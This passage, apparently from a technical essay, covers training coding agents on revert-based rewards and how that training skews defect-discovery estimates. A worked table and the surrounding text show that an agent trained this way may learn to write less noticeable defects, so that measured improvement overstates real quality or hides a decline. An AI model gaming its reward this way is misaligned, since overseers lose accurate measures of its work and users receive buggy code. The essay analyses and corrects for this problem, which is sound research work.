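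The drawback is that the policy can learn only what the reward model has learned. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, at merge time, pull requests that later needed a fix differed little from the others in features such as size and review activity. They suggest that the useful signal is in the code itself, and cite a model that predicted later modification from the code changes with an AUC of 0.671. That is better than chance, but many modifications have nothing to do with defects. The reward model can also be wrong about code unlike its training data, and such errors become more likely as the policy moves further from the checkpoints that produced that data.

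### When training changes what people discover

All these corrections use a discovery curve from old commits, but training on reverts can change that curve. The agent gets less reward for defects that people find, so it learns to avoid those, and the remaining defects are harder to find on average.

Suppose that, in the earlier example of 1,000 commits, training halves the number of crashing defects but leaves the number of quiet ones unchanged.

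| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Crashing defects | 100 | 50 |
| Quiet defects | 100 | 100 |
| True defect share | 20% | 15% |
| Reverted by day 90 | 80 | 45 |
| Discovery probability | 40% | 30% |
| Defect share estimated with the old 40% | 20% | 11.3% |

The agent has improved, but the old correction makes the improvement look almost twice as large as it is. It could also hide a decline. If additional quiet defects had raised the defect share to 25%, with 50 crashing defects and 200 quiet ones, teams would revert 55 commits and the developer would estimate a defect share of only 13.8%. The same would happen if the policy learned to write less noticeable defects.

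Rad and colleagues acknowledge that error rates may drift as the policy changes, and Egashira and colleagues saw them drift within 50 steps. In Zhang's experiment the share of wrongly rewarded programs stayed flat or declined, so drift is not inevitable. Data from commercial agents can't show how much drift to expect. Kraishan found less later activity in files that Copilot had changed than in files people had changed. This could mean that Copilot's code needed less work, or that fewer programmers returned to those files and had a chance to notice a defect.

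A related problem occurs when a decision determines how much of its outcome can be observed. *Decision Support under Prediction-Induced Censoring* (2026) studies how to estimate demand when the decision-maker's choice of threshold hides part of it. Skipping the hidden cases makes the estimates too low, so the proposed method rewards choices that reveal more of the demand. For a coding agent, a similar reward might favour edits that come with tests and error messages, because these help people find defects sooner. Nobody appears to have tried this, and it would have to be added to the reward for correct code, because tests and error messages expose defects without fixing them.

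The developer therefore has to refit F(t) as training continues. For the mathematics tasks, Cai and colleagues could update their estimate of mistaken rejections during training by sending a random sample of rejected answers to a second model. Hidden defects have no equally quick check, because a new 90-day discovery probability takes 90 days to measure, and the policy has changed by then. Audits of recent commits can reveal a change sooner, and the developer can slow the policy's training until they do. A shorter horizon also gives faster feedback, but it relies on even fewer of the defects, and those are the easiest to find.
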